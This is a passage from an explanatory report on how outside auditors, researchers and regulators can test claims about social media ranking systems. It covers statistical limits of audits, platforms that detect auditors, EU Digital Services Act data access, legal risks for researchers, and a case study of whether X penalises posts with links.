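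An auditor can separate the two rankers by finding users who don't behave like the rest. Suppose some campaigners like petition posts twice as often as ordinary ones. Once the learned ranker has picked up this pattern, it gives the dog petition a score of 0.24 for them and puts it first, while the rule-based ranker still gives it 0.06 and puts it third. The auditor could create such users by having test accounts like every petition and twin accounts like the same number of ordinary posts.

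If petitions climb in the trained accounts' feeds, the rule-based ranker in the table can't be the one in use. But a real platform might combine a learned model with a written penalty. The dog petition would then score 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12 for campaigners, so it would still climb in their feeds, but less than under the learned model alone. Timing is another clue, because a written penalty can apply from the hour the site introduces petitions, while a model needs time to learn how people react to them. Checking this requires feeds saved in the first days.

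No outside test can distinguish the two systems if the learned ranker gives every user the same reduction and never updates it, because both then produce the same output for every possible user and post. They differ only in whether a manager typed in the 0.5 or it came from a training run. To find out, the auditor needs the code, a document or a witness.

### Clean tests and the word "never"

One clear counterexample disproves a claim that a platform never does something, as happened with Facebook's promise not to recommend political groups. The auditor needs a record of what appeared and when, and the recommended group has to be political by any reasonable reading of the promise.

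No similar shortcut exists for proving the promise true. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) states this as a theorem. Suppose an auditor can ask a system N questions, and each has a fixed answer that either breaks the promise or doesn't. To be certain that no answer breaks it, she must ask all N. If she skips one, a system that breaks the promise only on that question would give her the same answers as a system that never breaks it.

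If w of the N answers break the promise and she asks B questions at random, the chance that she misses every violation is

C(N − w, B) ÷ C(N, B)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With a million possible questions, 100 violations and 10,000 random questions, that chance is about 37%. On average she would find one of the 100.

Clean tests do set an upper limit on how common violations are. If a share p of all recommendations break the promise, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean tests an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean recommendations support a limit of 1%, and 3,000 support a limit of 0.1%. On a platform that makes a billion recommendations a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean a million violations a day.

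Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients and warns that "zero events detected" doesn't show a treatment is harmless. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. This matters for feeds too, because if coders recognise only 60% of the posts that break a promise, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n.

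The tests must also be independent. In the earlier example, 40 test accounts recorded 4,000 items, which were equivalent to only about 367 independent ones. If all 4,000 were clean, the limit would be roughly 3/367, or 0.8%, rather than 3/4,000, or 0.075%.

Finally, the limit applies only to the items the auditor sampled from. Many insider claims concern posts that users did not see, and a sample of feeds contains none of those. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) covers the first stage of ranking systems, which selects the items to consider. Its theorems give an upper limit on how many relevant items that stage missed, but only if the auditor samples randomly from the items it left out. Only the platform has the full list of those items, though outsiders can rebuild part of it from the posts of accounts that volunteers follow, as Epstein and colleagues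 did on X.

### The bouncer problem

An official explanation implies a general rule, but a user sees only one case. Le Merrer and Trédan compare the user to a man whom a nightclub bouncer turns away, supposedly for wearing white shoes. He can check that his shoes are white and that he was refused entry, but not whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes. If the true reason was the colour of his skin, the explanation would still fit everything he knows.

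For any single yes-or-no decision, exactly half of all possible rules based on legitimate grounds would have given the same answer. An acceptable-sounding rule therefore always fits the decision, whatever the real reason was.

Suppose a bouncer turns a man away and blames his white shoes. If the bouncer then admits someone else in white shoes who matches the first man in every respect the club is entitled to consider, something other than the shoes decided who got in. Le Merrer and Trédan call these two visitors an incoherent pair, and they prove that at least one such pair exists if and only if the decisions depend on a forbidden feature. One user with one explanation therefore can't detect the inconsistency, which shows up only when people compare many decisions.

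To see how long a search might take, they trained 30 small neural networks to sort bank customers into good and bad credit risks, using a dataset of 1,000 customers. They then swapped sensitive details between real profiles. Swapping employment, sex and status, age and foreigner status all at once changed 4.25% of decisions on average. Swapping only sex and status changed 0.27%. At those rates, a tester would need about 106 pairs in the first case and 1,700 in the second for a 99% chance of finding an incoherent one. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, but those numbers correspond to 99.9%.)

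Explanations for recommendations are harder to refute than explanations for refusals. If white shoes mean refusal, they can't also mean entry, but a platform can recommend one video without ruling out another. The explanation "You watched cooking videos" doesn't imply that everyone who watched them will get this video, so two similar users with different feeds don't contradict it. Facebook's ad notices were easier to refute because they mentioned a location no advertiser had chosen, an error that could be checked.

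### When the platform can recognise the auditor

So far the auditor has received the same answers as everyone else, but that may not hold if the platform can tell which questions are hers. According to a 2025 Reuters report reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, internal documents show that Meta removed apparent scam ads from the searches it believed Japanese regulators were making. Meta said this was not misleading because the ads were also removed from its platforms.

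*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator who puts yes-or-no questions to a system and compares the share of yes answers for two groups. The system fails if the gap exceeds a set tolerance. With 400 questions, 200 about each group, changing one answer moves that group's share by 1/200, or 0.005, so two false answers can hide a gap of 0.01.

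In general, hiding a gap requires altering at least as many answers as the size of the gap multiplied by the number of questions about the smaller group. If only 40 of the 400 questions concerned one group, altering a single answer could hide the same gap. An auditor can make concealment harder by asking about both groups equally often.

If about half the answers are yes, the measured gap in an audit of this size has a standard error of 0.05, so the 0.01 difference that two altered answers make is too small to support conclusions about all users. Altering two answers therefore matters mainly when a regulator applies a strict pass mark and the system is just on the wrong side of it. Hiding a gap of 0.20, which would be good evidence of unequal treatment, requires altering 40 answers.

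To catch alterations, the auditor can include questions whose true answers she already knows, perhaps because she has asked them through ordinary accounts. Her chance of detecting at least one altered answer is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

where n is the number of questions in the audit, m is the number of altered answers, k is the number of questions with known answers, and q is the probability that the platform fails to recognise such a question as a check. Each check exposes an alteration with probability q × m/n, and the formula gives the chance that at least one of the k checks does so. With n = 400 and k = 50, the results are:

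| Altered answers (m) | Gap hidden | Detection if q = 1 | Detection if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 22% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 72% | 47% |
| 40 | 0.20 | 99.5% | 92% |

A modest number of checks will therefore usually detect a large deception but rarely a tiny one. If the platform altered only two of its 400 answers, the auditor would need to know the truth about roughly 310 of the questions to have a 95% chance of catching the deception, and she would then have little need for the platform's answers.

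### Private knowledge and hidden questions

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, 2024) proves that if a platform's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions can beat random sampling. With such a model, the answers an auditor gets place no limits on the answers to the questions she didn't ask. Modern ranking models are very large, so the result is relevant to them.

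Auditors can do better if they know something about the right answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a content moderation auditor who has a collection of posts that any competent system should leave up. If the answers she receives treat two groups equally but are wrong about many of these posts, she has reason to suspect that ordinary users get different answers.

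This protection provably disappears if the platform knows what the auditor knows, because some set of answers will then look both fair and honest to her. A regulator who tests a system with a famous public dataset therefore gains little. The analysis is deliberately pessimistic in assuming that the platform recognises every audit question and sees them all before answering any. But it also makes the optimistic assumption that an honest system always meets the auditor's expectations, when an honest but unusual system might not.

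Godinot, Azogagh and their co-authors propose hiding from the platform which questions the auditor checks. The platform first answers a large set of questions and commits to the answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves a random selection of the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching entries from a database without revealing which ones. One retrieval from an 8-gigabyte database took less than four seconds.

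They calculated the benefit for seven combinations of dataset and protected group, assuming a platform wants to hide half of its unfairness. On US data about defendants' risk of reoffending, grouped by race, the number of altered answers rose from 39 in an ordinary audit to 156 with hidden questions. With 50 checks, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%. On a dataset of hateful posts grouped by language, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the original gap was tiny and the smallest group made up 8% of the data.

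These gains are probably overstated. In all seven cases, the number for hidden questions corresponds to a platform that erases its whole gap, whereas the number for an ordinary audit corresponds to one that hides half. Godinot and colleagues chose the larger figure because the platform would need a safety margin against an unlucky random selection. But their theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, not the minimum needed. Spreading the questions over a larger set also doesn't help by itself, since 10 altered answers among 2,000 are as hard to find as two among 400.

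The method also needs the platform's cooperation and a question set that resembles real use. A platform could behave well on the agreed set and badly elsewhere.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which organisations such as hospitals or employers each send a language model their own private questions, instead of an agreed set, and share only counts of the answers. The researchers assume that the platform can't tell these questions from ordinary traffic.

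Relying on many auditors adds the risk that some of them are working for the platform. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, the true gap was −0.23, and two dishonest auditors were enough to make the model look fair. One defence is to compare each auditor's reports with that auditor's earlier ones and give less weight to those that don't fit. With this defence, a clearly unfair model never passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models that were only slightly unfair remained hard to judge.

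### What a finite audit certifies

Even if every answer is true, an audit certifies only the decisions it covered. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair a system could become after passing an audit while still giving the same answers to every audited question. The possible increase in the gap between two groups is at least

(N − B) ÷ s

where B is the number of audited cases and s is the size of the larger group. N is the number of cases in which a different decision would widen the gap, namely refusals in the favoured group and acceptances in the other.

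For example, a system might judge two groups of 1,000 people each, accepting 500 in the favoured group and 450 in the other, a gap of 0.05. N is then the 500 refusals in the favoured group plus the 450 acceptances in the other, or 950. If the auditor checks 400 of these 950 cases, the gap could still grow by (950 − 400) ÷ 1,000 = 0.55. If she instead picks 400 of the 2,000 people at random, only about 190 of them will be among the 950, and the gap could grow by about 0.76. To rule out any increase, she would have to check all 950.

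The limit gets worse if the audit must also estimate the current gap accurately, because the auditor can no longer use all her questions on the cases that matter most. But the calculation assumes that the company can change any unaudited decision. When Verma and colleagues tested real types of model, including neural networks, the increases stayed below the theoretical figure.

The calculation also assumes that nobody checks again. If the gap grew by 0.55, a second random sample of a few dozen current decisions would reveal it. Repeated audits are therefore far more valuable than a single large one, especially for ranking systems, which change often.

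### From yes-or-no answers to feeds

Most of these results concern systems that accept or refuse. Parts of them carry over to feeds if the auditor asks yes-or-no questions about the feed, such as whether a given post appears in a given user's first 100 places. She can then compare the share of yes answers for left-leaning and right-leaning posts. Godinot and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other measures and to systems with more than two possible answers, if the auditor can calculate how much one answer can change the result. The 3/n limit carries over unchanged.

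The detection formula applies poorly to feeds because it assumes that every question has one true answer, and two identical accounts often see different posts. Suppose that repeated questions about feeds get a different answer 30% of the time even when nobody interferes. Fifty checks would produce about 15 mismatches on an honest platform and about 17 on a platform that had altered 10% of its answers. Chance alone moves the count by about three, so the 99.5% in the table would fall to almost zero. The auditor would need about 1,200 independent checks to detect the difference at three standard errors.

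Posts also compete for places in a feed, so a change in one answer changes others. No agreed set of questions could cover every combination of user history, available posts and time. Feeds from volunteers partly avoid this difficulty because they record what the platform served to real people in ordinary use.

One of the recent results does deal with recommendations directly. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, ask what a regulator can conclude from a published harm score, meaning the average score that a detector gives to the recommended items. Detectors may score two versions of the same harmful post differently, so the average can fall while users see as much harm as before. Their repair is to group equivalent versions and give each one the highest score in its group. It follows that

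harmful share ≤ average score ÷ α + η

where α is the lowest of these repaired scores among the harmful groups and η allows for labelling errors. In an invented catalogue with α = 0.85 and no errors, an average score of 0.20 guarantees that at most 23.5% of recommendations are harmful. Without the repair, the lowest score for a harmful item is 0.10, and the same average guarantees only that the share is at most 200%, which is no guarantee at all.

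This result covers any mix of recommendations the platform might choose, but it depends on grouping the versions correctly. Burnat and Davidson left out sampling error and tested the idea only on synthetic data. The result bounds how much harm users see but doesn't show which part of the ranking system caused it.

All the results about deception describe the worst case, and they aren't evidence that any platform behaves that way. If an insider says that a company shows auditors a cleaner feed than it shows the public, outsiders can test the claim because it is about an effect. They would compare the feeds of accounts the company knows belong to auditors with the feeds of similar ordinary users, and look for a difference above the noise floor.

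## Access granted by platforms or required by law

Outsiders face these limits because they see only what a system shows them. A platform can give researchers more access, either voluntarily or because a law requires it, but the researchers then have to trust whatever the platform still controls.

Extra access helps mainly by removing confounders. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) recounts that the first outside evidence of biased ad delivery appeared in 2013. Researchers took until 2019 to show that the platforms' own algorithms contributed to the bias, because competition between advertisers and differences in how people use the sites could also have caused it.

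### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

During the 2020 US election, Meta and university researchers ran experiments that outsiders could not have run alone. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes how consenting users were randomly assigned to the usual ranked feed or a chronological one for three months, starting in late September. More than 23,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram. Meta could switch the feed itself and log what each person saw, whereas researchers in the independent 2023 experiment on X had to pay people to stay on one tab.

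People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the same team removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Those people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events, but their opinions did not detectably change. Facebook's staff had linked viral posts to misinformation by 2019. The experiment supports their account of what people saw, but not the further claim that reshares changed people's politics within three months.

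Both experiments changed individual users' feeds while their friends kept the normal feed. They can't show what would happen if Facebook turned off ranking or reshares for everyone, since publishers would then adapt their posts to the new feed.

### The control group's feed changed

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the 2023 paper had not accounted for emergency changes Facebook made to its ranking around the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which the control group used.

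Suppose 4% of posts in the chronological feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 5% in the ordinary ranked feed and 2.5% in the ranked feed under emergency rules. An experiment comparing the chronological and ranked feeds would show that ranking reduces such posts from 4% to 2.5% during the emergency, but increases them from 4% to 5% in an ordinary month. Randomisation works properly in both cases, but the first result doesn't apply to the ordinary system.

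Guess and colleagues replied that they had already warned in their paper that results might differ at another time or under a different algorithm. This fairly answers the charge that they overclaimed, but readers couldn't learn from a general warning that the control feed changed during the study. The criticism doesn't show that the ordinary ranking would have changed opinions, because nobody ran the experiment with that ranking.

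Michael Wagner, whom the project invited to observe its work, judged the studies rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Researchers in future collaborations could reduce this problem by requiring a dated log of every ranking change made during the study.

### What EU law requires

The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, and Bekavac and Mayer, in their audit of X's code, outline the duties that matter most for testing claims about ranking:

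| Article | The platform must | Use to someone testing a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Describe its main ranking parameters in plain language | Provides an official statement to test, but not the weights |
| 37 | Undergo independent audits | Gives auditors a view of internal evidence |
| 38 | Offer a feed that isn't based on profiling | Provides a second feed for comparison |
| 40(3) | Explain the design and logic of its ranking to regulators | Helps the public only if regulators publish what they learn |
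| 40(4) | Give vetted researchers non-public data for studying systemic risks | Could reveal internal scores or experiments |
| 40(12) | Give qualifying researchers access to public data | Provides posts and their counts |

Article 38 doesn't require the feed to be chronological, so a platform can rank it by overall popularity instead. A difference between this feed and the personalised one therefore can't be attributed to personalisation alone.

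The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that platforms should present profiling and non-profiling feeds equally, and should stop collecting data to profile users while the non-profiling feed is on. Outsiders could test the second point with two cloned accounts. Both would use the non-profiling feed for a week, but only one would watch cooking videos. If that account received more cooking videos than the other after both switched back to the profiling feed, the platform had probably used the week's viewing to profile it.

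Article 37 audits happen every year, and the platform chooses and pays the auditor. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the resulting documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and have built a searchable library of them. The auditors check compliance with the DSA, so a platform can pass without anyone examining a whistleblower's claim.

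### Posts that researchers can't retrieve

Large platforms mostly provide public data through research interfaces, which let approved researchers search for posts and obtain details about them. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) compared two of these interfaces with what users see. They used one test account to scroll through TikTok's "For You" feed for seven weeks around the German election of February 2025, and another to scroll through Instagram's "Explore" feed from July to November 2024, during the US campaign. They recorded more than 4,000 posts in total, then looked for them in TikTok's and Meta's interfaces.

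About 25% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts were missing. The Instagram figure reflects an old rule under which Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered that threshold twice:

| Minimum followers | Introduced | Recorded posts below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.45% |
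| 100 | November 2025 | 2.47% |

The current gap is probably larger than 2.47%, because that figure covers only the follower rule and leaves out posts that have since disappeared.

Disappearing posts probably explain most of the TikTok gap. By 4 March 2025, 23.3% of the recorded posts were no longer available on TikTok. The researchers queried its interface between March and June, so it may have returned nearly everything still on the site. Someone studying what people saw in February would still lack the missing posts, some of which had already passed a million plays.

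Only 54% of the political TikTok posts were still online in March, compared with 79% of the others. TikTok may have removed them for breaking its rules, or campaigners may have deleted them after the election. Either way, a researcher who used the interface to test a claim about borderline political videos would probably find too few of them.

The interfaces can't replace test accounts or donated feeds, because even a complete set of posts would not show who saw them or in what order. They also omit much of the information attached to each post. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 pieces of data and Meta's interface provided 100. The missing fields included "integrity_review_decision" and "sharing_friction_info", whose names suggest that Instagram reviews some posts and makes some harder to share. As with Google's leaked attributes, the names alone don't show how Instagram uses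 the fields.

Delays and deletion rules limit tests of sudden changes. TikTok warns that view counts in its interface can be up to ten days old, so a researcher couldn't have used these counts to find a jump within hours, as Graham did for Musk's tweets. TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete posts that are no longer available, which can remove data needed for a before-and-after comparison.

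The interfaces also limit the size of a study. The test accounts saw 200 to 300 posts a day in about an hour of use. If 400 volunteers each saw 250 posts a day, downloading the records for those posts would use up TikTok's daily limit of 100,000. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week. If each post needed its own search, a week's queries would cover four days of one person's feed.

### The first vetted requests

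Article 40(4) could provide much better evidence because it covers data the public can't see. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that researchers have asked for records of the platforms' own A/B tests. If an insider said a new formula increased angry posts, such records could show what happened to users who were randomly assigned to it.

A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks her independence, data security and research plan. If she passes, the regulator of the country where the platform has its EU base sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. For most of the large platforms, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

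Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe applying for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Their team wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria. The applicants worked full time at universities but had not proved it, because their documents were in a language the regulator doesn't officially use. They also hadn't sufficiently justified the data and time periods they asked for.

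Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns reports in notes on a 16 September conference talk that regulators had not approved any. They may have approved some since, but no news reports of an approval had appeared by early December. Approval would not bring the data immediately either. A law firm's guide on Mondaq lists possible appeals, requests for amendments and mediation before a researcher gets access.

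The scheme also covers only systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children, on the designated platforms, so a claim that a small delivery app underpays desperate drivers would not qualify. Researchers might be able to request source code, since Bekavac and Mayer find nothing in Article 40(4) that excludes it, and they could base their requests on the 13 dead-ends in X's code.

### The fine on X

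On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The Law Society of Ireland's *X's €120 million fine a first under DSA* (2025) reports three breaches: the blue checkmark's deceptive design, a lack of transparency about advertising, and a failure to give researchers access to public data. None of these findings shows how X ranks posts.

Elon Musk, X and xAI Holdings filed appeals on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. X objects to how the Commission handled evidence and access to documents, according to MLex's *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act court appeal*. No ruling has been reported.

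The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok breached their duty to provide public data. X rejected about three-quarters of researchers' applications for access, while TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to a conference report on Snurblog.

### Legal risks for outside testers

Researchers who collect data themselves may break a platform's terms of service. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge this conflict in their own study. TikTok and Meta prohibit automated collection outside their research tools and restrict combining research data with outside data, but checking whether a research interface is complete requires both.

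A platform can end a study by closing the researchers' accounts, without going to court and even if the researchers have broken no law. Imana and colleagues cite Facebook, which shut down accounts that New York University's Ad Observatory used to study political advertising.

In the United States, researchers long feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. Christian Sandvig warned of this risk in his 2014 work on audits. He and other researchers, who wanted to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination, later sued the government. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that merely violating a public website's terms is not a crime under that law, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced a threat of prosecution. Other courts don't have to follow that decision.

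Researchers could still be sued for breaking a platform's terms of use. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the federal hacking law. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement through its own scraping and its contractors' fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. HiQ sold the data it collected, so a university might face a smaller claim for damages, but the university's test accounts could break the same kind of term.

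Researchers in the EU have a stronger position when they collect public data for work on systemic risks. In announcing its fine on X, the Commission objected that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping. That supports the view that Article 40(12) protects some scraping, but X's appeal is pending, and Bekavac and Mayer say the wider question is still under debate. Article 40(12) doesn't mention fake accounts, and data protection law applies to any personal data that researchers collect.

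### Inspectors, courts and trusted readers

Regulators can demand evidence that volunteers' feeds don't contain. Under the DSA, the Commission can order a platform to provide access to its databases and algorithms and can appoint outside experts to examine them. In January 2025, the Commission asked X for internal documents about its ranking system and ordered the company to keep documents on future changes until the end of the year. This kind of order helps test insider claims because it preserves records before anyone knows which changes will matter.

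In February 2026, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, asked Meta, TikTok and X for information including how many users had been exposed to harmful content. The companies challenged its demands in the High Court and lost (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026). Regulators can also order changes, as the EU did in November when it told TikTok to change its "For You" feed over a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). But regulators choose which claims to investigate, and the public may never see the evidence behind their decisions.

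Court cases can put more evidence on the public record, as Pandu Nayak's testimony about Google's use of clicks did. In a case against the hotel comparison site Trivago, experts for both sides analysed how its algorithm chose the most prominent offer. The Federal Court of Australia found in 2020 that the payment Trivago received for each click strongly influenced the choice, although its advertising had suggested that the site helped people find the cheapest rate. Such disclosure is powerful, but it is rare because someone must have grounds to sue and the ranking must matter to the case.

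A trusted third party could instead read the code and report only whether the claim is true. This would suit a claim that a written rule or weight exists, provided the inspector saw the live settings as well as the code. It would work less well for a claim about the effects of a learned model. The inspector would also need access to past versions, because the current version would not show a boost that the company had already removed.

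Imana and colleagues propose letting auditors query a platform's model without seeing its code. An auditor submits a post or advertisement and a list of users whose relevant characteristics, such as gender, she knows. The platform uses its model to score the item's relevance to each user, adds random noise to protect the users' privacy, and returns the distribution of scores. The auditor can then compare the scores for different groups without waiting for anyone to click.

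The noise means audits need larger samples. For one measure of fairness in job advertising, the researchers calculate that an audit would typically need four times as many users as it would without noise, and never more than 6.34 times as many.

An auditor could also use queries like this to run the test of X's paid checkmark that Bekavac and Mayer propose, without X having to hand over its model. She would still have to trust X to answer her queries with the live model, and she would need separate evidence about the filters.

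## A case tested several ways: does X penalise posts with links?

Many writers and publishers believe that X shows a post to fewer people if it contains a link to another website, so some put the link in the first reply instead. Outsiders have tested this belief with public data, controlled posting and X's published code, and the people who run X have both confirmed and denied it.

### What X's owner and staff have said

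| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Elon Musk | Posts with links get less reach |
| October 2025 | Nikita Bier, then head of product | "Links are not deboosted" |
| 13 April 2026 | Bier | "Fake news", replying to a post that said links bring penalties |
| 28 July 2026 | Bier | Mark Zuckerberg doesn't need to put links in replies "anymore" |
| 29 July 2026 | Musk | "We haven't for over a year", when asked if X no longer penalises links |

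PPC Land (2026) reports that in 2024 Musk described the lower reach of posts with links as a by-product of an algorithm that rewards content for keeping people on X. His 2026 reply implies that X did penalise links until some date before 29 July 2025. Both of Bier's denials came after that date and were about the present, so they don't contradict Musk. Musk's two statements are harder to reconcile with each other, because if the lower reach was only a by-product, X had no separate penalty to remove and would have had to change what its algorithm rewards, which Musk didn't mention.

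Some of the disagreement is about what "penalise" means. Roboin's *Is “posts with links are penalized” on X a myth?* gives Bier's fuller explanation from October 2025. He accepted that posts with links reach fewer people, but said this was because readers open the link and forget to like or reply, so the system lacks a clear sign that the post is good. Jay Baxter, an engineer at X, added that people like such posts less often even when no penalty applies. X was testing an iPhone browser that keeps the post visible while people read the linked page.

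Bier therefore denied that X deliberately lowers the scores of posts with links, while many users complained that fewer people saw theirs. Both could be right. Steven Adler, an AI safety researcher, suggested in July 2026 that X might never have penalised links directly but that indirect pressures against them might remain.

Retellings blur these differences. *X Product Head Nikita Bier Confirms Link Penalty Removed* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports in its headline that Bier said the penalty ended over a year ago. Bier said only "anymore", which could also mean the new browser had made the workaround unnecessary.

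In April Bier also said that clicks on links were higher than ever, according to Roboin's *X says link deboosting is a myth*. That could be true even if each post with a link still reached fewer people, because people may be posting more links or clicking on more of those they see. Traffic figures can mislead too. According to Kucharski's *How much does X suppress Substack links?*, Chris Best, chief executive of the newsletter platform Substack, reported a recovery in traffic from X in 2025. Best then explained that X's new browser was loading linked pages before users saw them, so the rise was probably at least partly artificial.

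### Millions of posts by different authors

Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing The Secret Power*, analysed two collections with more than 40 million posts in total. One was about military aid to Ukraine, from November 2022 to March 2023, and the other about the 2024 US election. For the comparison of links they used only original posts, 1.8 million from the first collection and 7.2 million from the second. They divided each post's views by its author's number of followers and took the median for each type of post:

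| Post contains | Ukraine, 2022–23 | US election, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0.246 | 0.056 |
| Link to a news outlet | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Link to an unclassified website | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| Link to another social platform | 0.150 | 0.024 |
| Link to another post on X | 0.097 | 0.029 |

In the first collection, posts without links got about seven to eight times as many views per follower as posts linking to news. In the second, they got four to five times as many. The gap was similar for left-wing and right-wing news sources, and for reliable and unreliable ones. Galeazzi and colleagues argue that such a consistent gap suggests that the algorithm, rather than readers' interests, is the cause, but they acknowledge they can't prove this without access to the system.

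If readers react less to links of every kind, as Baxter says they do, the gap would be just as consistent even without a penalty. Accounts that post links also differ from those that don't. One account in the election data averaged 38 posts a day, 97.5% of them with links. A news organisation may have millions of followers who rarely open the app, which lowers its views per follower whatever it posts. Comparing each author's posts with links to the same author's posts without them would remove many of these differences.

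In the table, even posts that linked to other posts on X got at most about half as many views per follower as posts without links. A penalty for sending people away from X can't explain that. In the Ukraine data, links to other social platforms also did much better than links to news, even though those platforms compete directly with X.

The smaller gap in 2024 doesn't show that X had relaxed a penalty, because the two collections covered different subjects and researchers gathered one through Twitter's API and the other by scraping.

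Buffer's *Do Posts with Links Affect Content Performance on X?* (2025) covers 18.8 million posts from 71,000 accounts. Buffer sells software for managing social media accounts. In August 2025 the median engagement rate for posts with links was zero for ordinary accounts and 0.28% for accounts that pay for X Premium. The medians for text posts were 0.40% and 0.90%, respectively. Buffer concluded that links from ordinary accounts had been "effectively invisible" since March 2025.

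A median of zero means that at least half the posts got no reactions, though people may still have seen them. A small drop in the average can be enough to move the median from one to zero. Suppose a small account's posts with links get 0.75 reactions each on average, and reactions occur independently. About 47% of the posts will then get none, so the median is one. If the average drops to 0.65, about 52% get none and the median falls to zero.

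An engagement rate usually means reactions divided by views. If Buffer calculated it that way, its figures measure how readers responded to the posts they saw, not how many posts X showed them. Image posts from ordinary accounts had half the engagement rate of text posts, although viewing an image doesn't take anyone away from X.

### Why the *New York Times* loses to an aggregator

In April 2026 the analyst Nate Silver wrote that X substantially punishes links, and Bier disputed it. With help from the AI model Claude, Laura Hazard Owen of Nieman Journalism Lab then collected the 200 latest posts from each of 18 large accounts. Fifteen belonged to news publishers and three to aggregators that post breaking news without links. She added up each post's likes, comments and reposts. Daring Fireball's *Nieman Journalism Lab* (2026) quotes her description of the method.

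The *New York Times* had more than 50 million followers, put links in 88% of its posts and got a median of 383 reactions, according to MediaCat's *Why Catturd beats the New York Times on X*. Globe Eye News, an aggregator with fewer than a million followers, posted no links and got a median of 8,418. Fox News linked in only 9% of its posts and did better than other traditional news organisations. But the Daily Wire got modest engagement despite linking in only 27% of its posts.

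Owen compares 18 accounts that differ in much more than their use of links. In a passage reproduced in *Do links hurt news publishers on Twitter?*, she acknowledges that many other factors affect engagement. Bier blamed the posts themselves and accused the *Times* of "bulk posting 100 links per day with 1-sentence captions". X's rule against repeated posts by one author would also reduce the reach of an account that posts so often, with or without links.

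The same data would allow a fairer comparison. About 24 of the 200 *Times* posts had no link, and about 18 of the Fox posts had one. If the *Times* posts without links also got only a few hundred reactions, links would not be the main reason the *Times* got fewer reactions than Globe Eye News.

### Where the 94% comes from

Articles about links on X often say that a link cuts a post's views by 94%. The figure comes from Jesse Colombo, an economic analyst who published the same post with and without a link in October 2024. PPC Land (2026) reports his counts as 3,670 views with the link and 65,400 without it.

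The figure came to sound more authoritative as others repeated it. In *Elon Musk Is Going To Drive Journalists Off X*, Burack calls it Colombo's estimate that a link can reduce reach by "as much as 94%". By July 2026, PPC Land was presenting it as a finding of its own review of X's code. The number can't have come from the code, which contains no view counts and which X released more than a year after Colombo's test.

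A single pair can differ this much by chance. Galeazzi and colleagues found that views per follower roughly follow a log-normal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. Suppose about two-thirds of an account's posts get between 0.37 and 2.7 times its typical number of views. About one pair of equally good posts in 24 would then differ at least as much as Colombo's did, and in half of those pairs the post with the link would get fewer views. People who get a dramatic result are also more likely to publish it.

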